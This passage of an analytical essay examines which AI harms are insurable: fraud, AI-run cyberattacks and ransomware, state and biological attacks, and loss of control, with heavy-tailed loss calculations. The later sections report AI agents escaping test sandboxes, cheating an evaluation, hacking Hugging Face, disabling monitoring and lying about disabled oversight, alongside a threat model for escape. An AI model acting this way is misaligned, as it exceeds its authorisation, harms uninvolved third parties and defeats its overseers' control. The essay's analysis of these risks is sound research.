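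The total damage this adds depends on how wealth is distributed among the targets. Suppose 1,000 firms have at least $100,000 to lose, ten times as many have at least a tenth as much, and so on down, and no firm has more than $10 million. The cheaper attack raises the number of worthwhile targets from 1,000 to 100,000, but the money exposed rises only from about $560 million to about $1 billion, because nearly all of the new targets are small. On these assumptions, cheap labour mainly adds frequent, modest losses, the kind insurers handle best.

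The attacker could also spend the savings on large targets. For $2,000 he can now make 100 attempts on a single firm, and if each had an independent 2% chance, at least one would succeed about 87% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a defence that stops the first attempt will probably stop many of the others. But an agent that changes its approach after each failure would still have a better chance over many attempts than in one, so large firms would face more risk too.

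A skilled hacker can manage only a few intrusions at a time, but thousands of people can run the same model at once. Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human* suggests that one person could in theory run hundreds or thousands of ransomware campaigns. When a new model makes some kind of attack easier, unrelated criminals gain that ability at the same time, so insurers may face correlated claims from unrelated firms in the same month, even though no common supplier has failed.

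This arithmetic doesn't apply to spies or terrorists, because they aren't trying to make a profit. Lack of skill has often limited them more than lack of money, so the added risk from AI depends mainly on how much of the missing skill it can supply.

### Insuring against other people's intentions

Insurers have covered theft and arson for centuries, so a loss can be deliberate and still be insurable. They won't pay the arsonist, but for the victim, a fire set by a stranger is as much a matter of luck as one caused by lightning. However, criminals respond to what their victims do, which makes the losses they cause harder to insure.

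Suppose criminals rob 100 of 1,000 firms each year. Half of the firms install a new defence, and the criminals turn to the other half. The insurer sees no claims from the protected firms and a 20% claim rate among the rest, so it offers a large discount for the defence, even though there are still 100 robberies. Once the other firms have installed it too, the criminals have a strong reason to find a way round it, and the discount proves too generous. Fire doesn't adapt to sprinklers, which is one reason past claims are a better guide for a fire insurer than for a cyber insurer.

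The insured firm also has little control over the threat. An insurer can reward it for training staff and keeping backups, but the firm cannot stop a stranger in another country from obtaining a better model. Insurance can even make matters worse, because an intruder who finds the policy in the victim's files learns how much to demand. Berliner's eighth condition, that cover should give nobody a reason to commit a crime, is therefore harder to meet for ransom payments than for most other losses.

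### Fraud

The best official figures on fraud come from the complaints about online crime that Americans send to the FBI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, an average of $20,699 per complaint. The 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, about 4% of total losses.

The average loss in AI-related complaints was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the difference comes from investment scams, which are unusually expensive, so it doesn't mean that AI doubles what a fraudster can take. Investment scams made up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints, and they accounted for $632 million of the $893 million lost in AI-related complaints. Among investment scams alone, the gap was much smaller, with an average loss of about $145,000 where the victim mentioned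 AI and $118,500 overall.

The true share of fraud that involves AI is probably above 4%, because a victim fooled by a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned. The FBI makes the same point, but its evidence is weak. It says the total of more than $8 billion lost to investment scams demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap between $632 million and $8 billion would look the same if most of the scams had used no AI.

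*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates the true cost of online crime at $148.2 billion and that of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The group adjusted the FBI's data to account for unreported crimes. Both of its figures are about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share is still about 4%, and the estimate adds no information about how often fraudsters use AI.

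Companies reported surprisingly little AI-related fraud. Scams in which criminals use business email or impersonate executives to redirect payments cost more than $3 billion in 2025, but complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $30 million of that. One more fraud the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled the $30 million, so the figure could vary widely from year to year.

Fraud fits the sceptical case well, because the losses are numerous and mostly separate. Total reported losses rose by about a third in 2024 and by 26% in 2025, but an insurer that set new prices every year could probably keep up. Many victims may not be covered, however. People aged 60 and over lost $352 million in AI-related cases, and much of that was presumably savings they had themselves sent to the criminals, which few household policies would replace.

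Sceptics answer that the protection should sit at the point where money moves, and for fraud this answer is strong. A bank can delay an unusual transfer, and an employee can ring a colleague back on a known number, whichever tool produced the fake voice. The FBI says one operation against cryptocurrency investment scams has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024. These defences will sometimes fail, but each failure costs one victim a limited sum.

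### Attacks on computer networks

Cyberattacks range from locking up a dentist's files to disrupting companies around the world, as NotPetya did. Fraud figures show how much people have lost, but the best evidence on AI-run cyberattacks comes from tests and a few individual cases.

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result shows that an AI model could take over a small, badly defended network, but not that it could take over a bank's. Newer models may well do better.

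Anthropic had already disclosed a similar real case in November 2025. A group that the company believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude also made things up, including login details that did not work, which slowed the attackers down. These are the company's own estimates, and outsiders can't check most of them.

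The first ransomware operation attributed to an AI agent was cruder. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report for the security company Sysdig, describes an agent that broke into an exposed server, moved on to the victim's main database, encrypted more than 1,300 records, deleted other data and left a ransom note. When a login failed, the agent found and fixed the problem in 31 seconds. Clark called the operation "end-to-end" AI but later clarified, according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, that a person had set up the infrastructure, supplied the first credentials and chosen the victim. The security company Expel adds in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) that this person seemed unskilled.

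The agent had not kept the key needed to restore the data, so the victim could not have recovered it even by paying. Such failures are bad for insurers, because paying a ransom sometimes limits a claim by costing less than rebuilding the victim's systems. If more attackers use agents they barely understand, victims will lose that option more often. They will also have less reason to pay, which might eventually make the crime less profitable.

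Clark found nothing new in the individual techniques. He worries about the cost, which he thinks is close to zero for a criminal who runs the agent on a stolen account. At that price, agents can try every old weakness against every neglected system. This is the hundredfold increase in targets from the earlier example, and it mostly threatens small organisations that nobody previously bothered to attack.

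The case may not have involved frontier AI. Financial Express reports that Microsoft researchers suspect the attacker used a modified open-weight model, one that anybody can download. If they are right, the developer could not have watched for misuse or closed the account, as Anthropic could with the espionage group, and a policy aimed only at the most capable models would not have covered the attack.

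We don't know how common such attacks are. Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI, and it recorded no losses for those 16. But its ransomware loss figures usually omit lost business and repairs, and a company that finds its files encrypted has no obvious way to tell whether a person or an AI agent did it.

The sceptics' best reply on cyberattacks is that defenders have the same tools. Trout and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. A software company that uses such a model before criminals do can repair the flaws first. Anthropic's staff also used Claude to analyse data from the espionage campaign.

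But a repair protects only those who install it, and the ransomware agent relied partly on weaknesses that had been public for years. The reply therefore applies better to large software and cloud companies, which have security staff and can update their systems quickly, than to the schools, hospitals and small agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about. Better tools also need someone to use them, and a hospital may not be able to afford that person.

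The sceptics can also point out that people still have to choose victims, set up servers and collect the money without being caught. These bottlenecks limit the number of attacks a gang can carry out much more than the size of any one attack. Insurers can probably price a growing number of separate ransomware cases by raising premiums and demanding better security. But an attack through software that thousands of their customers share would leave them with the same accumulation risk as a faulty AI model.

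### When the attacker is a state

Insurers have long excluded war, because it can destroy many insured properties at once and no private company has the capital to pay for that. Some sell war cover separately, on terms that let them withdraw it quickly. According to CSIS, shipowners lost their war-risk liability cover for the Strait of Hormuz on 5 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran.

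Insurers have struggled to apply this exclusion to cyberattacks. Those that refused to pay Merck after NotPetya relied on wording about hostile or warlike action, but a New Jersey appeals court decided in 2023 that the wording did not cover an attack on a civilian company's computers. By then Lloyd's had told its insurers to write clearer exclusions. From 31 March 2023, new standalone cyber policies in its market had to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's security or its ability to function. The policies also had to set out how the insurer and the customer would decide which state was responsible.

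Under such a clause, a company's cover can depend on how an attack affects others. Suppose a state-backed group encrypts a hospital's records and causes a $3 million loss. If the attack harms only that hospital, the policy may pay. If the same malware also shuts down much of the country's health service, the insurer can refuse to pay, even though the hospital's own loss is the same. Excluding systemic attacks is sensible for the insurer, but it leaves the hospital to bear the loss, with little hope of recovering the money from a foreign government.

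Proving who was responsible could also become harder. Anthropic could study the espionage group's activity because the group used its service. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would leave the developer no records to study. If criminals and intelligence agencies use the same models, their attacks may look more alike. A victim could then wait years to learn whether its insurer will treat a loss as the result of a crime or a state attack.

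### Biological attack

Damage from a deliberately released pathogen could spread without a natural boundary. After a hurricane, premiums from unaffected regions pay for losses in the damaged one, but a pandemic may leave no region unaffected. Trout and colleagues put biological weapons among the risks that need arrangements beyond ordinary insurance. The main dispute is whether AI makes such an attack noticeably more likely.

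The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

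The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the sequence, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the people with AI considered AI less useful as the weeks passed.

The secondary results look slightly better for AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74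 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. A real attack would be harder because it would also require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which the trial left out. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill in using them have improved.

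Other studies find a much larger effect when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked with AI for up to 13 hours and beat experts on several tests. They were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026). The AI models often did better on their own than the novices they assisted, which suggests that the novices weren't getting everything they could from them.

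The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on how much AI helps in practice as mixed. One recent study found that AI gave substantial assistance with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, while earlier studies found little or none. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI helps mainly with digital work and that practical skill is still a substantial barrier. But they also discuss a direct reply to Hong and colleagues, according to which people overstate this barrier and current models can accurately guide a user through making a known human virus.

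In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes tests of the two models, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

Both findings could easily be true. A model may be of little use to a student who has never grown a cell and still save months of work for a trained team with its own laboratory. Chan and colleagues suggest that states may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but that even a small improvement could matter more in their hands. Hong and colleagues did not test trained teams, and their trial ended more than nine months before Anthropic reported on Mythos 5. Anthropic's statement is a company's judgement about a model without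 its safeguards, and it doesn't establish that a team could complete an attack or how often one would get hold of such a model.

We can't tell from either source how many people will try, which may matter as much as how much AI helps each of them. Suppose that ten groups attempt a biological attack in a decade, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a pandemic. The total chance is about 1%. If AI makes each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the total rises to 1.4%. If AI also increases the number of groups to a hundred, it rises to about 13%. These numbers are invented, but they show how AI could greatly increase the danger even if its measured effect in a laboratory trial is modest.

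The downstream defence that biologists discuss most is screening by companies that make DNA to order. An attacker still needs the physical DNA, so these companies can stop an order whichever model helped to design it. Chan and colleagues call this a critical control point but note that many screening systems look for similarity to known dangerous sequences. AI could help people produce working designs that look unfamiliar. Machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory could also reduce the number of orders that reach these companies.

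The sceptics' replies are therefore weaker for biology than for fraud or ordinary cybercrime, even though the practical bottlenecks are real. Defenders can use AI to design vaccines faster, but they still have to test, manufacture and distribute them while the disease spreads. A bank can budget for missing one fraudulent transfer in a hundred, but if DNA companies miss the same share of dangerous orders, a single missed order could cause more damage than all the fraud the FBI has ever recorded.

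## Loss of control as a harm without a limit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term loss of control for situations in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An AI system might work against the people trying to stop it, which a virus would not do however deadly the pandemic. Insurers need to know the most they could lose, and with loss of control they may be unable to find out, so people who want policy designed around catastrophe rely heavily on this case.

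### Four steps to an unlimited loss

The argument has four steps:

1. A capable AI system pursues an aim that its operators did not intend.
2. It acts across many computer systems, so the damage is not confined to one site or one customer.
3. The means of correction, such as monitoring and shutdown, fail together with the system, because the system evades or disables them.
4. The damage therefore continues until something else ends it, and nobody can state a maximum loss in advance.

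Loss of control can begin without malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent had learned a different aim from the one they intended, and training hadn't revealed the difference.

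The second step depends on what people allow a system to do. A customer-service chatbot has few opportunities to cause widespread damage, while an agent that can rent computers, run code and log in to other companies' services has many more.

The third step matters most, because the damage from an ordinary accident usually ends when somebody intervenes. Engineers stopped the flow of oil from BP's well after 86 days, and CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes. Suppose the total damage from a runaway system is $1 million after one day and doubles every day. The total is $4 million if its operators stop it on the third day, about $1 billion if they stop it on the eleventh, and about $1 trillion if they stop it on the twenty-first. Real damage wouldn't grow so neatly, but the total would still depend largely on when someone regained control.

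Engineers normally protect against such delays by adding safeguards. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in a hundred, and they fail independently, all three miss only one in a million. But if the system finds a way to defeat all three at once in one case in a thousand, complete failure becomes about a thousand times more likely. Insurers face the same problem with correlated losses, except that here the protections fail together.

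Strictly speaking, the maximum loss is everything people have, including their lives. The argument is that nobody can establish a lower maximum. The risk therefore violates Berliner's condition on maximum possible loss, and a policy limit would again protect only the insurer.

### Why compensation fails too

Compensation starts to fail long before the worst case, because a developer can't pay more than it is worth. The catastrophe from the first section has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, an expected cost of $10 billion a year. If the developer responsible is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $1 billion a year. If it could eliminate the risk for $4 billion a year, society would gain but the developer's shareholders would not. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay the damages a court could award. The prospect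 of paying therefore doesn't fully deter it.

A government could pay some of what the developer could not, as long as it could still tax and borrow. But if a disaster destroyed the state, there might be no court to hear a claim and no treasury to pay it. If it killed everyone, there would be no claimants, so an insurer could sell cover against human extinction very cheaply, but the policy would be worthless to the buyer.

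*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore calls literally existential risks "obviously" uninsurable on a commercial basis. It adds that the government could keep some of the incentive to reduce risk by acting as insurer of last resort and charging developers premiums that reflect their risk. Developers would pay before any disaster, so the premiums could affect their behaviour even if nobody survived to receive compensation.

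The people who run AI companies have another reason to be careful, since they would die too. But a developer who thinks the danger is tiny, or that a competitor will take the same risk anyway, may still go ahead. The developer also gets the profits, while the rest of the world shares the danger.

### How far experts disagree

Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think such catastrophes are implausible, either because AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. It describes the likelihood as uncertain and the possible severity as extreme.

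The report's evidence on existing systems is mixed. In laboratory experiments, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In one experiment, a model copied what it had been led to believe were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. But models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and they could not reliably complete important steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting computers. To escape human control, a system would also need to combine several such abilities over a long period outside the laboratory. The report concluded in February 2026 that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

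Part of that assessment is now out of date. The report said that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress, but in July a large group of agents kept up an attack on another company for days.

Another objection is that, even if each step is possible, we can't infer how likely the maximum loss is from not knowing its size. If that ignorance were enough, we would have to treat almost any powerful new technology as a potential catastrophe. I think this objection is sound as far as it goes, so those who argue that loss of control is a harm without a limit also need evidence that the steps are likely. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence for the first three steps but none for the fourth, because people regained control in each case.

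### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, with some usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped their isolated test environments, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

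OpenAI asked Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is based on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI chose the period the investigators examined, 7 to 13 July. As Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes, they also lacked records of some activity and used AI agents to help them read the rest.

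The agents were only trying to pass a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI says its models had never solved 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. OpenAI's version of the scoring system did not make the check they were worried about, so the attack gained them nothing. One agent noted in its reasoning that the work was "arguably unauthorized" but added that it served the goal.

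The known damage was small. The agents obtained credentials and limited private data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently related to the tests. OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was affected. In September the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, so the attack evidently did not ruin the company.

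Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI then stopped the tests and quarantined the research model's weights. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, says that OpenAI, by its own account, learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

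OpenAI then searched its records for similar cases. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that by 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations, including four Australian government bodies. The search covers roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, and Hugging Face remained the most severe case OpenAI had found. The California complaint alleges unauthorised access to or attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. It also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

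California also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had made only 27 such incidents public. No court has yet tested the allegations, and the figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. An agent that gets onto the internet without permission is out of control in one sense, but its operators can still switch it off. None of the cases described here meets the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

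Other developers had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Security failures or near misses

On one reading, these were familiar security incidents. OpenAI had removed safeguards, its test environment had flaws and its staff missed warnings. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, emphasises the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. OpenAI had reason to notice earlier, since in late May one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet.

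OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* further supports this reading by stating that the safeguards on OpenAI's released products would have detected the activity as unsafe. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, still considers an existential catastrophe from AI very unlikely, but Exame notes that this is his personal estimate and that the investigation did not measure that risk.

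On the other reading, they were near misses. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* sets out several of the reassuring points, including that AI systems have cheated on tests for years, but argues that attempts to play down the event miss the point. An AI system did go rogue, and its trivial aim is little comfort, since the attack did not depend on the aim being important. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot". The company explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw a security issue and later understood that misaligned behaviour had driven the intrusion.

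Who the victims were also matters to this second reading. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian agencies had agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. The contracts that limit what OpenAI owes its customers don't bind third parties like these, so they may be able to recover more than a customer could. But they can't negotiate precautions or refuse the risk. California argues in its complaint that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments.

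California doesn't fit neatly into either camp. According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue AI systems run amok" as science fiction and blames OpenAI's culture. Yet he also says the company endangered the public, and he is seeking a court order to change how it works. OpenAI replies in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the state is singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That argument may help OpenAI in court, but it weakens the first reading, because one company's carelessness cannot fully explain the problem if every developer has it.

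If these incidents were ordinary security failures, better isolation and monitoring should make them rarer, shorter and cheaper, even as models improve. If they were near misses, agents should keep finding new ways out after each repair, and the damage should grow with their abilities. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the blogger thezvi expects the second outcome. He argues that better safeguards will not be enough unless developers change the training that produces such behaviour, which nobody yet knows how to do.

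Later events partly support each prediction. Agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, 54 days before the alert of 19 July. When a research model got out again on 20 September, OpenAI detected it within minutes, and the model apparently only contacted an outside chatbot. That was a large improvement, but it came after OpenAI had strengthened its security. According to the California complaint, the training run also continued for another two hours before people stopped it.

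The evidence about monitoring is more worrying because it bears on the third step of the argument. The Associated Press reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI also disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also describes research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If supervision weakens as the possible damage grows, a record of small, contained incidents is a poor guide to later ones.

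### What the pauses reveal

The companies knew more about these incidents than outsiders did, and stopping their own work was expensive. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, its post about its next model.

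OpenAI said the August pause was a response to both the July attack and the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September. So the pause delayed some training without stopping the company from releasing a more capable product.

The second pause was shorter but broader. After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found, and blocked internet access. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

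The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. They had found the weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year, and one could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

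Anthropic took narrower measures and did not stop all training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

The direct losses alone do not easily explain these decisions. Competing companies would not normally stop some of their most valuable work because an intruder had read five datasets. They might have done so to reassure regulators and customers, but the work they did during the pauses suggests that they also feared a worse incident. But OpenAI judged that it could deal with the immediate danger in 11 days, which suggests it did not think an irreversible loss of control was close. Even this inference is uncertain, because a company that feared such a loss might still resume work if it expected its rivals to continue.

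## How to weigh rare catastrophes against frequent small harms

A company deciding whether to resume training must weigh a cost it is sure to bear against a disaster that may never happen. Governments face the same problem when they compare fraud, which costs people billions of dollars every year, with a pandemic or a loss of control over AI. If they compare expected losses, both sides can be right, because most harms may be small and insurable even if a few large events outweigh them all.

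### How much of the loss comes from the largest events

Statisticians often describe heavy-tailed losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(m ÷ x)^a,

where m is the smallest loss and the exponent a measures how quickly large losses become rare. At a = 2, losses above a given size are four times as common as losses above twice that size. At a = 1, they are only twice as common.

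When a is above 1, a short calculation gives the share of the total that comes from the largest events. The largest fraction p of events are those above m × p^(−1/a). The average of all losses above any threshold is a ÷ (a − 1) times the threshold, and the average of all losses is a ÷ (a − 1) times m. The largest fraction p of events therefore accounts for

p × p^(−1/a) = p^(1 − 1/a)

of the total. The top 1% of events carries 10% of the loss at a = 2 and about 66% at a = 1.1. Typical events look much the same in both cases, with half of all losses below 1.4m in the first and below 1.9m in the second. Someone who knew only the typical incident could easily miss the difference.

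When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Real losses are finite, so their average depends heavily on the size of the worst possible event. Suppose a is 0.7 and the smallest loss is $1 million. If no event can cost more than $1 billion, the average loss is about $24 million. If the worst event can cost $1 trillion, the average is about $208 million. An insurer that pays at most $10 million per event expects to pay an average of about $4.3 million in either case. It can therefore set a price without knowing how large the worst event could be, but a government needs to know that to estimate the average harm.

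Several estimates put cyber losses in this range. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) reports an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal identities lost per data breach. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and about the same for nuclear accidents. For comparison, *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses and 1 to 2 for most major damage insurance.

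Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, found even lower exponents, mostly below 0.5. They used a commercial database of more than 132,000 cyber events between 2008 and 2020, but only 3,792 had a recorded loss and complete information about the company. In 719 malicious data breaches, the median loss was $530,000 and the mean was almost $25 million. If expensive events are more likely to have a published cost, the sample could be unrepresentative of the full database.

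An infinite mean also undermines the pooling that makes insurance work. Chen and colleagues prove that when independent losses follow such a distribution, an insurer that holds equal shares of many of them is more likely to lose above any given amount than an insurer that holds a single loss of the same total size. A similar result holds when losses are capped, if the cap is high enough. Low policy limits restore the ordinary benefits of pooling, which is another reason insurers rely on them.

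The most recent estimate concerns events that hit several companies at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events. They measured size by the number of victims, because claims show what insurers might pay and not the full economic loss. Their results imply an exponent of 0.74. (They report 1.74, but this describes the probability of a loss of exactly a given size, and one must subtract 1 to compare it with the other figures.)

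Henderson and colleagues then extrapolated to events larger than any in their data. They assumed that the largest event in the sample, the attack on the file-transfer program MOVEit, cost $2 billion. Their averages imply an event at least that large every 4 years, one of $20 billion every 28 years, one of $200 billion every 206 years and one of $2 trillion every 906 years. Dividing each loss by the years between events gives roughly $0.5 billion, $0.7 billion, $1 billion and $2.2 billion a year. On these figures, the rarer events add more to expected loss, even though most insurers would never see one.

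These estimates are very uncertain. The 206-year figure has a standard deviation of 621 years, and the number of victims is only a rough guide to cost. A lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean, fitted the data slightly better than the Pareto, though the difference was not statistically significant. Henderson and colleagues chose the Pareto to explore the worst case. They also consider a $200 billion loss manageable for the global insurance market, since two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more. But insurers paid for only part of those disasters.

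Nobody has established an exponent for AI losses, and one taken from cyber losses could be too high or too low. Shared models could make very large AI losses more common than very large cyber losses, and human checks on AI agents could make them rarer. An exponent estimated from refunds and copyright claims would also not be a reliable guide to loss of control, which would come about in a different way.

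### What a clean record proves

Nobody has recorded a global catastrophe caused by AI in the roughly four years since ChatGPT's release. Suppose catastrophes occur at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in four years is e^(−4r), which falls to 5% when

r = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

With 95% confidence, the record rules out only rates above about three catastrophes every four years. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in any year would be 53%, and hardly anyone in the debate believes the danger is that high.

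The record also gives little evidence for choosing between the views people actually hold. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is 99.6% if the yearly chance is one in a thousand, and almost 100% if it is one in a million. It would take about 600 such years to bring the upper bound on the yearly chance down to 0.5%.

Even this calculation assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful because the models keep changing. If the rate had doubled every year, the same four years without a catastrophe would be consistent with a rate of up to 1.6 a year in the latest year and 3.2 in the next. The early years involved less capable systems, so they are weak evidence about current ones. The record is even weaker evidence about human extinction, because nobody would be alive to observe a record that included it.

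AIUC's finding that recorded incidents grew more slowly than use doesn't supply the missing evidence about rare catastrophes, since it describes frequent events. Evidence about the steps that lead to a catastrophe is more useful. The 2026 agent incidents showed that some of these steps can happen. If capable agents repeatedly tried and failed to escape well-designed restrictions, that would be evidence that a catastrophe is less likely.

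### A break-even probability

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the probability. Suppose ordinary AI harms cost $50 billion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The two have the same expected cost when the yearly probability of the catastrophe is

$50 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.005,

or 0.5%. Above this, the catastrophe accounts for most of the expected harm, and below it, ordinary harms do. If ordinary harms cost $500 billion a year, the break-even probability rises to 5%. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, it falls to 0.05%.

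A constant yearly chance of 0.5% adds up to about an 18% chance over 40 years. On these figures, someone who thinks a $10 trillion catastrophe has a 1% chance over that period should conclude that ordinary harms matter more.

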